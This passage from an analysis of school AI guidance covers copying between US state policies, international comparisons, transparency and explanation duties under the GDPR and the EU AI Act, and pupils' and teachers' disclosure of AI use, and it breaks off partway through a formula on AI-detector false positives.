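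Uncredited borrowing doesn't show up in citations, so the researchers also searched the texts for shared wording. They found 6,239 identical ten-word phrases. There were far fewer acts of copying, because the phrases overlap, and a copied 30-word sentence contains 21 of them. Quotations from the same law would also count. The researchers then used a language model that turns sentences into numbers to score how similar two sentences are, and found 88 shared sentences that were practically identical.

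Wyoming is the clearest case of a state reusing TeachAI's toolkit. The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) includes TeachAI's seven principles (purpose, compliance, knowledge, balance, integrity, agency and evaluation) and most of the discussion questions that go with them. One of the questions, on transparency, is whether districts' contracts require software providers to disclose any AI in their products and get approval for it first. The department credits the toolkit. TeachAI offers its sample for "illustrative purposes" and licenses the toolkit for non-commercial reuse with credit, so states that copy it with credit are doing what TeachAI intended.

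The Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2026) also reuses the structure of TeachAI's sample. It has the same subtitle and nearly the same headings, and it opens with TeachAI's first sentence, with "our students" changed to "Utah students".

Reuse on this scale can mislead reviewers who read the documents one by one. Boser and Hensley criticise states for vagueness about cheating and quote a passage from Utah as a "clear and straightforward" exception. That passage matches TeachAI's sample text almost word for word. They also commend Delaware for suggesting that teachers assess how a pupil produced a piece of work as well as the finished product, wording that also appears in TeachAI's toolkit.

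Before the language-model check, both human coders had decided that Delaware's guidance did not discuss deepfakes. They changed their answer after Claude identified a sentence about bullies who use AI to impersonate others. That sentence appears verbatim in TeachAI's toolkit, so a state that adopts the toolkit's list of risks is coded as discussing deepfakes even if it gave the subject little thought.

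The codebook can miss AI-assisted writing for the same reason. TeachAI discloses that some of the toolkit's co-authors used AI, mainly to help them word ideas. A department could copy text from the toolkit, truthfully report that its own staff used no AI, and still publish AI-assisted prose.

### Who writes the guidance

Twenty-two of the 36 documents credit their contributors. Memon and colleagues counted 565 named people, as well as organisations and groups. Of the 491 people whose employer they could identify, 43% worked for schools or districts and 28% for the state education department. Non-profits supplied 8%, so organisations like TeachAI mostly influence the guidance through their publications rather than through people on the drafting committee. One exception is the Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance*, which names advisers from Common Sense Media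 and the EdSAFE AI Alliance, two organisations that work on children's safety with technology.

Teachers are credited as contributors to the guidelines in 15 states, administrators in 14 and pupils in five. No state credits parents, although 30 of the documents mention families. These counts are lower bounds, because 14 documents name no contributors and some of the teachers and officials surely have children at school. The researchers also found no teachers' union among the contributors.

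Wyoming's department advises each district to put parents and pupils on the team that plans its AI rules. Its own document had input from seven groups, including librarians, classroom teachers and school board members, but not parents or pupils.

The absence of parents probably matters especially for transparency. A technology director knows which programs a school runs and tends to worry about contracts and data breaches. A parent is the person most likely to ask why the software put a child in the lower group. Nobody has compared guidance that parents helped write with guidance they didn't, so it is hard to say whether including them would change the text. The American state documents don't yet allow such a comparison.

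### Comparisons across countries

Other teams have compared whole countries, usually with fewer documents and a looser method called thematic analysis. The researchers read for recurring themes and describe them in prose instead of answering fixed questions.

*AI Education Policy* (2026) compares guidance from American states with guidance from the four nations of the United Kingdom. Čotar Konrad and Lebeničnik's *Analysis of International National Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examines texts from six countries to provide a basis for Slovenian guidelines. Ivaniuk and Parashchenko's *European Practices of Teachers' Use of Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026) similarly examines five European countries for readers in Ukraine. TeachAI's *Guidance for AI in Education* surveys what governments had published.

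Crompton, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for generative AI policy and guidelines in K-12 education*, instead asked experts what such documents should cover. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses to each round.

| Comparison | Material | Method | Transparency | Pedagogical suitability |
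|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Education Policy* | Guidance from US states and UK education authorities | Thematic analysis, preliminary results | No theme of its own; nearest is AI literacy, including how AI works | No theme of its own; notes that some states give rubrics and phased plans, others only principles |
| Čotar Konrad and Lebeničnik | Croatia, Spain, two German regions, Norway, Canada, US | Thematic analysis | Not a research question; nearest is teachers' knowledge of ethics and law | Close to both research questions, on AI's role in teaching and in learning |
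| Ivaniuk and Parashchenko | Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, plus international recommendations | Comparative reading of official texts | A shared requirement, mainly to declare AI help | No heading of its own |
| TeachAI | US states to January 2025, a federal toolkit, nine other national or regional contexts, six non-profits | Synthesis into themes | Not among the six themes | "Centering the Purposes of Education" is the first theme |
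| Crompton and colleagues | Views of experts from 20 countries | Delphi technique and collective writing | Not among the eight topic areas | Nearest is curriculum integration |

Crompton and colleagues' other seven areas are data privacy and security, ethical and responsible use, equitable access, academic integrity, human oversight, generative AI literacy, and governance and review. "Transparent communication" does appear in a companion framework for keeping a policy up to date, but there it seems to refer to how a school or ministry communicates its policy rather than to telling a family what software does with a child's data.

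The US–UK comparison finds that American documents often present AI as innovation and preparation for work, with a strong concern about cheating, while British ones more consistently treat it as a matter of safeguarding and data protection. American schools might therefore take transparency to mean, first of all, that pupils are open about using AI in their essays, while British schools might think first of their own openness about data. This is an inference, since the study reports no separate finding on transparency.

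Čotar Konrad and Lebeničnik come closest to addressing pedagogical suitability because they asked about teaching and learning. They found that the guidelines combined high hopes for better and more efficient teaching with warnings about risks. The main proposals were to revise curricula so that pupils practise higher-order thinking, and to keep training teachers. Both proposals concern how schools should adapt to generative AI, and neither gives teachers a way to reject a particular tool.

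Ivaniuk and Parashchenko give the most detail on actual rules. In Austria, an upper-secondary pupil who uses AI in a final paper must declare it, and the supervisor records it. German education ministers want teachers to make well-founded decisions about teaching "with AI and without AI", and do not allow automatic final grades without human control. Italy's ministry gives schools procedures for choosing, piloting and monitoring tools. The French framework asks schools to use AI sparingly, and only where it has been shown to add value for teaching.

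That French rule is among the plainest statements of pedagogical suitability any ministry has issued, yet Ivaniuk and Parashchenko file it under an "ecological approach". The choice is understandable, since the French text cites the computing resources AI consumes as a reason for restraint. But a reader who skims their conclusions will learn that France cares about AI's footprint and may miss that it wants proof of a benefit to learning. As in the American study, the categories determine what a reader can find, although this comparison involved no counting.

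Their evidence for what the five countries share is also uneven. Portugal's education directorate had circulated a 2022 Council of Europe report on AI and human rights, which is not a national guideline for teachers. The sources Ivaniuk and Parashchenko list for the shared rules on privacy, declaring AI help and changing assessment come from the other four countries and the European Commission. It would be more accurate to say that four countries share these rules and that Portugal circulated a report.

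*Generativní umělá inteligence (GenAI) ve vzdělávání od mateřské školy po střední školu* (Černochová, Selcuk and colleagues, 2025) compares policies in Czechia, Israel, Latvia and Slovakia. It focuses on how ready and well coordinated each country was, so it covers governments' capacity more than transparency or pedagogical suitability.

### Agreement or borrowing?

Two states with similar guidance may have reached the same view separately, one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third party or restated the same federal law. Much of the agreement on privacy seems to restate federal law that Congress passed decades before ChatGPT.

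On matters other than law, the evidence on whether states worked independently or copied from one another is mixed. In favour of independent work, two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one state's document. The average overlap between two states' sources is 0.13, which Memon and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of sources both states cite by the number that either cites. Two states with 19 sources each (the median) would therefore share about four, and widespread copying would produce more overlap. Neighbouring states are also no more alike than distant ones.

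The identical sentences point the other way. So do the sources that states share, which are mostly federal laws and agencies and a few connected organisations. Digital Promise and Code.org, two of the most cited organisations, co-wrote TeachAI's first toolkit. Memon and colleagues discuss a 2026 content analysis of state guidance by Rasheed, who also attributes the shared vocabulary to policy diffusion. Adams, Rodgers and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns*, found both convergence and divergence when they compared policy in California, Texas, Florida and New York with federal guidance. They attribute this to political support, the capacity of state institutions and differing priorities. (Donnie Adams, who led that study, is not the Adams of the Alberta group.)

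TeachAI has also borrowed from the states. Oregon published its guidance in August 2023, while TeachAI's sample cites a version of ChatGPT from late September that year, and the toolkit refers teachers to Oregon's ideas for redesigning assignments. TeachAI then updated the toolkit in 2025 after analysing existing guidance, including documents from states that had drawn on the 2023 edition. Its survey of themes is circular in the same way, because some of the governments it found stressing the purposes of education were repeating the toolkit's own first principle. The expert panel is also linked to TeachAI, because Pat Yongpradit, who leads TeachAI, is one of the Delphi study's 26 authors.

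A copied sentence counts as much as an original one if the question is what rules a school in Utah or Wyoming has been given, because a Utah parent can hold a school to either. Copying matters more if the question is how many groups of educators thought about AI and concluded that suppliers must disclose it. Wyoming and TeachAI should then count as one group, or perhaps one and a half, since Wyoming's committee did read the text and its version includes a question on federal privacy laws that TeachAI's page lacks, so somebody exercised some judgement.

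Borrowing seems the better explanation for the similar wording, while shared law and older school rules seem to better explain the most common topics. Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that 36 jurisdictions examined the same problem and independently reached the same answer. Earlier drafts would settle some of this by showing whether a committee started from the template or arrived at it later. Memon and colleagues used only the latest versions, and only ten of the 36 documents have version numbers or a revision history.

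## Transparency of the AI system: explanations, notice and supplier documents

Transparency is hard to compare across guidelines because the word covers several duties that fall to different people. Pupils and teachers must say when AI helped with a piece of work. The other duties concern the system itself. Someone must explain its outputs, someone must tell families that the school uses it and what data it collects, and the supplier must give the school technical documents.

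Meeting one of these duties does little to meet the others. For example, a school can notify every family about its reading app and still not know why the app gave a pupil 41 out of 100.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Usual form | How a school could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining outputs | School to pupil and parents, with the supplier's help | A sentence or chart beside the score; a conversation | Pick ten results and have the teacher explain each to a colleague |
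| Notice | School to pupils and families; supplier to anyone who talks to its chatbot | Letter, privacy notice, message on the screen | Compare the software in use with the software the letter names |
| Supplier documents | Supplier to school, and in some cases to regulators | Instructions, test results, contract | Look for the intended use, the age range, known errors and results for different groups of pupils |

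The guidelines mostly ask whether a school has done these things without explaining how to do them, so the checks in the last column are only examples.

### How strong the wording is

The European Commission's 2022 guidelines list five questions about transparency for schools. One is whether staff "understand how specific assessment or personalisation algorithms work". This is a demanding standard for teachers without technical training. It also seems inconsistent with the advice, a few lines earlier, that schools may not need to understand how a system works as long as they can ask its supplier relevant questions.

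The European Commission's 2026 revision removes some of this tension by giving the supplier more of the work. Five of its ten questions are for teachers and five for the school. Teachers should still understand why a tool "makes certain recommendations", and see examples of why one pupil gets an activity and another doesn't. But the school now asks whether the supplier has provided "clear documentation", including the tool's "decision logic". The school also asks whether it has procedures of its own for explaining AI-supported decisions to parents in a "comprehensive, non-technical way". The Commission evidently expects some outputs to be "opaque or difficult to interpret", since another question is who deals with them.

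The Commission's questions about notice to families have become weaker. In 2022 it asked whether pupils or their parents were "involved in the decision to use the AI system". In 2026 it asks whether they are "informed about the role of AI" and can raise concerns or opt out "when appropriate", without saying when that would be. Outside the question lists, the Commission still recommends that schools involve parents in decisions. The revision also drops a question about whether a system makes clear that its social interaction is simulated and that it has no feelings, which is an odd omission after the arrival of ChatGPT.

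These are all questions, and a negative answer "does not necessarily block the use of the tool". The school may need to do more, such as asking the supplier for clarification or adding safeguards.

The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* covers transparency in a single sentence: it "should be clear how AI systems produce outputs", and teachers, pupils and others should be "informed when interacting with AI". This sounds firmer than a question, but it doesn't specify who has to explain how outputs are produced or how clear the explanation must be. A neighbouring principle makes schools and the national education system responsible for the impacts of their AI systems, so they presumably have to provide the explanation.

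Under Australia's 2023 framework for generative AI in schools, suppliers should make sure that users broadly understand a tool's methods and possible biases, and school communities should be told when generative AI affects them. Broad understanding is a lower standard than Scotland's, and suppliers can probably meet it.

UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI places much of the duty to explain on suppliers, who should tell public authorities what data they trained a model on and what methods it uses. This helps a school only if the authority passes the information on. UNICEF instead wants children and their guardians to receive information in language that suits the child's age.

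A parent in Scotland could not tell from the principle whom to ask. A parent whose school follows the Commission's questions could get a "no" to every one and still have no ground for complaint under the guidelines themselves.

### One recommended exercise, explained three ways

*Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of the Commission's online community for educators, uses an invented example to show what a good explanation could look like. Emma is ten and struggles with fractions. Her primary school uses an intelligent tutoring system, software that picks exercises to match a pupil's level, and it gives her more work on fractions. One of the report's sample explanations is the rule that if a pupil scores below 70% on fraction exercises, the system should recommend more tasks that build understanding of the concept.

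Suppose Emma answered six of the ten questions on her last quiz before the bell rang and got five right. If the software counts blank answers as wrong, she scores 5/10, or 50%, and gets the extra tasks. If it counts only the questions she answered, she scores 5/6, or 83%, and moves on to something harder.

Emma's teacher needs the most detail. She should be able to see the rule, the quiz behind it and the four blanks. It also helps to see that two more correct answers would have changed the outcome. Then she can work out within a minute that Emma ran out of time. Bellas and colleagues also want teachers to be able to intervene and assign tasks by hand, because spotting the mistake is of little use if the software keeps assigning the wrong exercises.

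Her parents need less, and the report suggests telling them briefly that the system identified a difficulty with fractions and adapted her tasks. Two other items on its list of good features would help them more: a warning that the recommendation may be unreliable if she hasn't finished all her quizzes, and the name of somebody to contact. Parents often know things that aren't in the software's data, such as that she was ill that week, and with those two items they could get the record corrected.

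For an eight-year-old using the same system, one or two sentences are enough: "You left some fraction questions empty, so here are a few more. Tell your teacher if they feel too easy." She can recognise the reason and knows what to do if it is wrong. Few eight-year-olds have learned percentages, so the 70% would mean nothing to her. Bellas and colleagues recommend adjusting tone and complexity to a pupil's age, but most of their sample wording, such as "algebraic factoring is your weakest skill", would suit a teenager.

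Another sample explanation gives the confidence level of a recommendation as 86% without making clear what is 86% likely. The figure could be the probability that the pupil is weak at the topic, that the recommended chapter will help, or that the software would make the same choice again. A teacher can't check this number, and it may well make her trust the recommendation more than she should.

An estimated test score is easier to check. The report shows screens from Santa, a commercial service for learning English that uses deep learning to estimate a pupil's score. In deep learning, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit past data. A teacher can open an explanation of how the service calculated the estimate, and she can also compare the estimate with the pupil's actual score after the test. If pupils with an estimate of 70 go on to average 58, the school learns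 that the estimates were too high for these pupils, which no explanation on the screen would have shown.

Emma's case is an illustration, and the report doesn't test its sample wording on children. The group warns that explainable AI may lead people to expect explanations to solve problems they can't, and it also wants schools to see evidence of better educational outcomes.

### What families have to be told

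Data protection law already gives European families a right to be informed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a school that decides how and why it processes personal data must tell people about that processing in concise, plain language, especially when the information is for children. The Commission advises schools to explain what data they collect, how and why they collect it, what they do with it and how they protect it.

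A half-page notice would be enough for the reading app. It would name the app and explain that it records the child's voice and that the school uses the score to form reading groups. It would also state who hears the recordings, when the supplier deletes them, whom to contact with questions, and what happens if a family would rather not take part. The 2026 guidelines include a question on whether the teacher can offer an alternative to families who are uncomfortable with how a tool collects or uses data.

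Before drafting the letter, the school has to find out which of its programs contain AI, which is harder than writing it. The Commission points out that suppliers may build AI into everyday tools such as word processors, sometimes without clear disclosure. A sensible start, which the guidelines also recommend, is to list the data the school gathers and the purpose of each item. The school then asks whether less specific data would serve each purpose.

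Article 50 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for chatbots and similar systems. Suppliers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This protects a pupil who chats with a homework helper, but not one whose essay a program scores in the background, because she never interacts with the program. For such cases, another rule in the Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but it doesn't apply yet.

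### Which school systems count as high-risk

The Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to schools
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can reach
- monitoring pupils for prohibited behaviour during tests

According to Bellas and colleagues, Emma's tutoring system falls under the second because it uses her results to decide what she learns next. The reading app that moves a child to a lower group probably does too. They see low or no risk in a program that drafts lesson plans from the curriculum without using data on individual pupils, since the teacher decides what to do with the plan.

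Exceptions apply to systems that don't materially influence a decision. The Commission describes four kinds of software that qualify: those that perform a narrow clerical task, such as spotting duplicate applications; those that improve something a person has already written; those that check afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern; and those that only prepare material for a later assessment, for instance by translating documents. A supplier that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

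None of the exceptions covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. A program that estimates each pupil's ability does this, so the exceptions will probably help suppliers of office software much more than suppliers of tutoring systems.

### What the supplier must hand over

The Act calls the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market a "provider", and an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a school, a "deployer". These definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers of high-risk systems must produce two main kinds of document. Detailed technical documentation lets the authorities judge whether the system complies. The instructions for use are for the deployer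 and cover in particular the system's intended purpose and proper use. Bellas and colleagues explain, in an example about essay grading, that this information should include how the system works, its limitations and its risks.

A school would normally see only the instructions, but the provider must also assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs so that results can be traced, and design the system so that people can oversee it. In the essay-grading example, Bellas and colleagues advise asking the provider for global explanations, which describe how the system evaluates essays in general, and local explanations, which describe why one pupil received a particular grade.

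The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers a provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions. If the brochure advertises automatic grading but the instructions cover only practice exercises, the school can raise the contradiction before it signs a contract. This check is harder with general-purpose chatbots, because a teacher who asks one to mark thirty essays may be using it for something its supplier never intended, in which case there will be no instructions for that use.

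Schools need supplier documents even where the AI Act doesn't yet require them. The GDPR obliges a school to carry out an impact assessment before it introduces a system that may pose a high risk to people's rights, and a school probably can't complete one without knowing what the system does with the data. In some countries, though, a ministry or local authority signs the contracts, so a head teacher can only ask whether someone there has read the documents.

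### The ban on emotion recognition

The Act bans emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether software falls under the ban depends on what it infers, whatever equipment it uses. In examples from the Commission's guidance on the ban, a school may use eye-tracking software during an online exam to check whether a pupil is looking at forbidden notes, but the school breaks the law if the software also detects that she is anxious. The ban also covers software that infers whether pupils are interested or paying attention, and emotion recognition during admission tests.

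In one example, trainee actors or teachers may use emotion recognition for learning in a role-play, provided that the results cannot affect their evaluation or certification.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial images. The ban therefore does not seem to cover a tutoring program that guesses a pupil is frustrated from the wording of his messages, although he might find it just as intrusive.

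### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in education by sixteen months. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The 2026 guidelines for teachers give the old date, so a school that relies on them alone would believe that its grading software already has to comply.

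| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the four educational uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

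The last row matters because the high-risk duties apply to systems on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A private school could in principle buy an essay grader in 2029 that meets none of the requirements, as long as the supplier launched it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. For state schools, if they count as public authorities, the 2030 deadline still applies. Many suppliers revise their products so often that the exemption may not last long.

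The European Union cited the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so without standards it has to guess how much documentation is enough. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

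Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that seriously affects them and is based on a high-risk system. The article has not been postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk have, so a family would probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the best legal basis for an explanation is the GDPR. Bellas and colleagues find such a right in its Article 22, which covers decisions that software makes without human involvement.

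The same amendment relaxed a training duty that had required organisations using AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. This may affect teachers more than the new dates do, because teachers will have to explain AI systems to parents.

### When the model cannot explain itself

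Some of the explanations the guidelines ask for may be impossible to supply. Bellas and colleagues show why with two versions of a tool that diagnoses car faults. The first works from rules and past cases, so it can explain a diagnosis by giving the rule, for example that a clicking sound while turning means a faulty joint. The second is a neural network, which converts the sound, the manoeuvre and the car's age into numbers, multiplies them by weights it has learned and returns an 85% probability that the joint is at fault. A mechanic would not recognise anything in that arithmetic as a reason for the diagnosis.

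The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks too, with vastly more weights, but they can also produce explanations of their own outputs when asked. If a teacher asks a chatbot why it gave an essay 6 out of 10, she gets a fluent paragraph about thin evidence and a weak conclusion. The model generates this paragraph in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the 6.

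A teacher can test an AI system's explanation of a mark by submitting the essay again with a different pupil's name at the top. If the mark changes every time she swaps the names and the explanation never mentions the name, the explanation has left out something that affected the mark.

No supplier of a language model can fully satisfy the Scottish sentence about how systems produce outputs if it is taken literally, and the Commission's question about "decision logic" raises nearly the same problem. Such vague wording could even do harm. A supplier under pressure to offer explanations can add a button that makes the model generate a justification for its marks. Parents would then receive plausible reasons that may have had nothing to do with the result, and they would be less likely to challenge the mark than if they had received no reasons.

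This objection doesn't affect most of the duties, though. Neither the letter to families nor the instructions for use depend on knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The instructions can state what the product is for, which age groups the supplier tested it with, what data it keeps and what mistakes it tends to make.

Testing doesn't need the model's own account either. One method that Bellas and colleagues recommend for essay scoring is permutation feature importance. It measures how much worse a program performs after somebody scrambles one of its inputs:

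importance of an input = average error after scrambling it − average error before

Suppose a program scores essays from separate measures of grammar, structure and vocabulary, and its marks differ from the teachers' by 0.5 points on average. A tester shuffles the grammar measure, so that each essay gets another essay's value, and the average difference rises to 1.4. The increase, 0.9, is the importance of grammar. If shuffling the structure measure raises the difference only to 0.6, structure has an importance of 0.1. The program depends mostly on grammar, which puts pupils who are still learning the language at a disadvantage.

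A language model processes the whole essay at once, so there is no separate grammar measure to shuffle. Instead, the tester has to simplify the sentences in the essays while keeping the argument, then check whether the marks fall. This takes longer but works on the same principle. The supplier is better placed than a school to run this test, and a school can reasonably ask for the results before it buys.

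Tests like these show how a system treats essays in general, but they don't explain why one pupil got a 6. Under Article 86, however, the pupil can ask the school that made the decision to explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A teacher who read the essay herself and used the chatbot as a second opinion can explain both. If she can only offer the chatbot's explanation, the chatbot made the decision, and she should mark the essay again.

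This answer doesn't work for the hundreds of small choices that a tutoring system makes every week, because no teacher can redo them all. For those, the school makes its real choice when it buys the software. Bellas and colleagues note that simpler models are generally easier to interpret but less accurate on complex tasks, and that education is among the fields that tend to put explainability first. Choosing fraction exercises for a ten-year-old is not a very complex task. A tutor that works from readable rules might pick slightly worse exercises than a neural network would, but Emma's teacher could find the four blank answers only because she could read the rule.

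## Disclosure of AI use by pupils and teachers

Schools and suppliers must give families notice, explanations and documents about AI systems, but the duty to disclose AI use falls on the person who did the work. If a pupil has a chatbot reorganise her essay at home, her teacher won't learn this from the supplier's instructions, and often only the pupil can disclose it. Her declaration keeps marks fair and shows the teacher what she can do without help, whereas a notice to parents protects a child from a system. Teachers may also have a duty to tell pupils when they use AI, because a pupil who gets comments on her essay has reason to care whether anybody read it.

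### One essay on a five-level scale

Some education departments make disclosure depend on how much AI use the teacher allows. OSPI's *Implementing AI* (2024), a classroom guide from Washington State's education department, sets out five levels of permitted use. Suppose Lena, 15, has to write a 600-word essay on whether her town should close its main street to cars. The last column shows invented examples of what she might write under it.

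| Level | What AI may do | What Lena must state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI assistance | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| 2. Brainstorming | Suggest ideas | That AI helped | "ChatGPT suggested eight arguments. I used the ones about deliveries and buses." |
| 3. Drafting | Write a first version, which she revises significantly | Which parts are the AI's and which are hers | "ChatGPT wrote a draft from my notes. I kept its order of arguments and rewrote everything except the second paragraph." |
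| 4. Collaborative creation | Write text that stays in the essay after she has checked and edited it | Where she used AI | "ChatGPT wrote paragraphs 2 and 4. I corrected the number of shops." |
| 5. Co-creator | Write much of the essay | Why she used AI, with citations | "ChatGPT played a shopkeeper and a cyclist so that I had opponents to answer. The conclusion is mine." |

Level 3 is probably the hardest to comply with, although it permits less AI use than levels 4 and 5. At level 4, Lena can identify whole paragraphs as the chatbot's. After a thorough revision at level 3, one sentence may combine the chatbot's argument with her wording, and she would have to keep the first draft for her teacher to see the difference. The scale also doesn't specify how much revision counts as "significantly revised".

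Level 1 requires no statement, but a pupil can break it by accident because word processors now often include AI. A teacher who chooses this level should also say whether grammar suggestions count as AI use.

OSPI reprints a class rule from the Peninsula School District that doesn't depend on levels. Pupils who use AI must add a short explanation of how and why they used it and which prompts they typed, and leaving this out "could be considered" dishonest. Under that rule, Lena's level 2 note would also have to include her prompt.

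### What other documents require

Austria has some of the most detailed rules, but only for the final paper that pupils write towards the end of upper secondary school. Pupils upload the paper to an online portal with a record of how they produced it. bitmedia's *Hilfestellungen zur Abgabe der Arbeit* (2026), the portal's help page, includes a model declaration in which pupils state that they have documented all technical aids, such as AI tools, in the record or in a list of aids. The declaration in bitmedia's *Hilfestellungen zur Abgabe der Arbeit* (2025) was more specific, with pupils promising to name the program and its purpose, for example translating a foreign source. fadi.at's *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI fuer die ABA*, a guide for pupils, goes further and calls for the program, its version and the prompt in a separate section after the bibliography.

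Attaching the signed declaration is optional. Before submitting, however, the pupil must confirm online that her legal declaration is correct and agree to let the portal send her paper to Turnitin, a company that checks texts for copying.

It is less clear what happens if a pupil leaves something out of her declaration. According to the model declaration, a paper with uncited sources counts as a feigned achievement that teachers cannot assess. A later sentence covers AI tools but gives no consequence. However, Austria's education ministry treats AI-generated texts as texts by other authors, according to Ivaniuk and Parashchenko's comparison of five countries. The rule on sources therefore probably covers a pupil who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph without citing it, but probably not one who forgets to mention that a chatbot helped her choose a topic.

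In the United Arab Emirates, pupils may not present AI-generated work as their own without disclosure or prior approval from a teacher, according to Gulf News. Breaches fall under the regulations on student conduct, and pupils may not use generative AI in formal assessments, as Communicate Online's *UAE Bans AI Use for Students Under 13 in Schools* reports. Under this wording, a pupil whose teacher approved a chatbot in advance seems to need no note on the finished essay, so another teacher who reads it later would not know that AI was used. The ministry may have changed the wording since, because Halawa (2026), in *UAE issues AI guidelines for school assignments and projects*, reported new guidelines on 28 November.

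The Chinese Ministry of Education's guide tells pupils to "avoid simply copying" AI content in homework and uses "never" only for cheating. This falls short of a ban on handing in AI text. The guide also does not require pupils or teachers to disclose AI use. Under these rules, a pupil who rewrites a chatbot's answer in her own words can probably hand it in without disclosing this, unless her school decides that the guide's general demand for academic integrity covers such cases.

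The Illinois State Board of Education advises districts to have users "disclose meaningful AI assistance when required", and leaves each district to decide what is meaningful and when to require it. Its examples for particular ages are more useful. Pupils in grades 3 to 5 practise citing where AI helped and what they changed. When they use an AI writing helper, they also note why they accepted or rejected at least two of its suggestions. Nine-year-olds can do this, and unlike naming the program, it makes them think about the suggestions.

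Illinois also sets the clearest duties for teachers. In one of the board's invented cases, a middle-school teacher drafts comments on pupils' work with AI, and a pupil asks, "Did you even read it?" The board suggests that the teacher explain the process openly, add a specific comment of her own to each piece and offer to talk with anyone who wants to. Staff should also record when an AI output influenced a decision about teaching or support, and what human evidence they used to confirm or overrule the output.

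| Document | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's scale | Cite or explain AI help, depending on the level | Not covered by the scale |
| Illinois | Disclose meaningful help when the district requires it | Explain AI-drafted comments; record decisions that AI influenced |
| Austria, final papers | Document AI tools | The supervisor records the pupil's use |
| China | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
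| United Arab Emirates, as reported | Disclose AI-generated work or get approval first | The reported rule concerns pupils |

The Austrian supervisor's record covers the pupil's use of AI, so it would not show whether the supervisor asked a chatbot to mark the paper. TeachAI's sample text, by contrast, gives teachers and pupils the same duty to disclose AI use.

### What disclosure does to trust

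The Illinois board followed its own advice by disclosing how it used AI to prepare its guidance. *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance* (Hancock, 2026) describes a note in the document explaining that the first drafts came mainly from ChatGPT, and that the board also used AI to find links, edit graphics and suggest what was missing. Bill Curtin of Teach Plus, an advocacy group that had pushed for the guidance, told Hancock that this openness "actually builds trust", because people now wonder whether almost anything they read is AI-generated.

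*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which adults judged people such as professors, analysts and managers. Participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Disclosure was therefore the better strategy only for people who expected to be found out.

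The effect may be weaker in a classroom. A teacher who has set level 2 expects to read that a chatbot suggested arguments, and she knows from months of lessons how well Lena argues, whereas the participants were judging strangers. But children may care more than adults do about whether their teacher wrote the comments herself.

How pupils react to AI marking may also depend on how much the teacher explains. The Illinois State Board of Education summarises a 2024 study by Chai and colleagues in which college students read invented scenarios and judged AI evaluators to be fairer than teachers. Much of this gap came from how much information the students expected to get about the evaluation, and the gap shrank when the researchers added explanations of the result. This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann, since students can think a procedure fair and still think less of a teacher who delegates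 her marking. Neither study establishes how younger pupils, such as twelve-year-olds, would react.

Chahna Gonsalves (2024), in *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations*, found that students at King's Business School in London often left out AI use although the school required a declaration, partly because they feared being penalised. Schoolchildren may behave differently. Some will fail to declare AI use out of confusion, since about a third of the American teenagers surveyed in 2026 didn't understand their school's rules.

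### What a detector can prove

If programs that detect AI-written text were reliable, teachers would have less need for pupils' declarations of AI use. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated. They did much better with essays by American eighth-graders, apparently because second-language writers use simpler vocabulary.

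Detectors and chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023, so a school shouldn't apply the 61% to a product it buys today. It should ask the supplier for the detector's current false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts it flags) among pupils like its own.

Even a low rate can mislead, because what a flag means depends on how many pupils cheat. Let p be the share of essays that contain undeclared AI text, d the share of those essays that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

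share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

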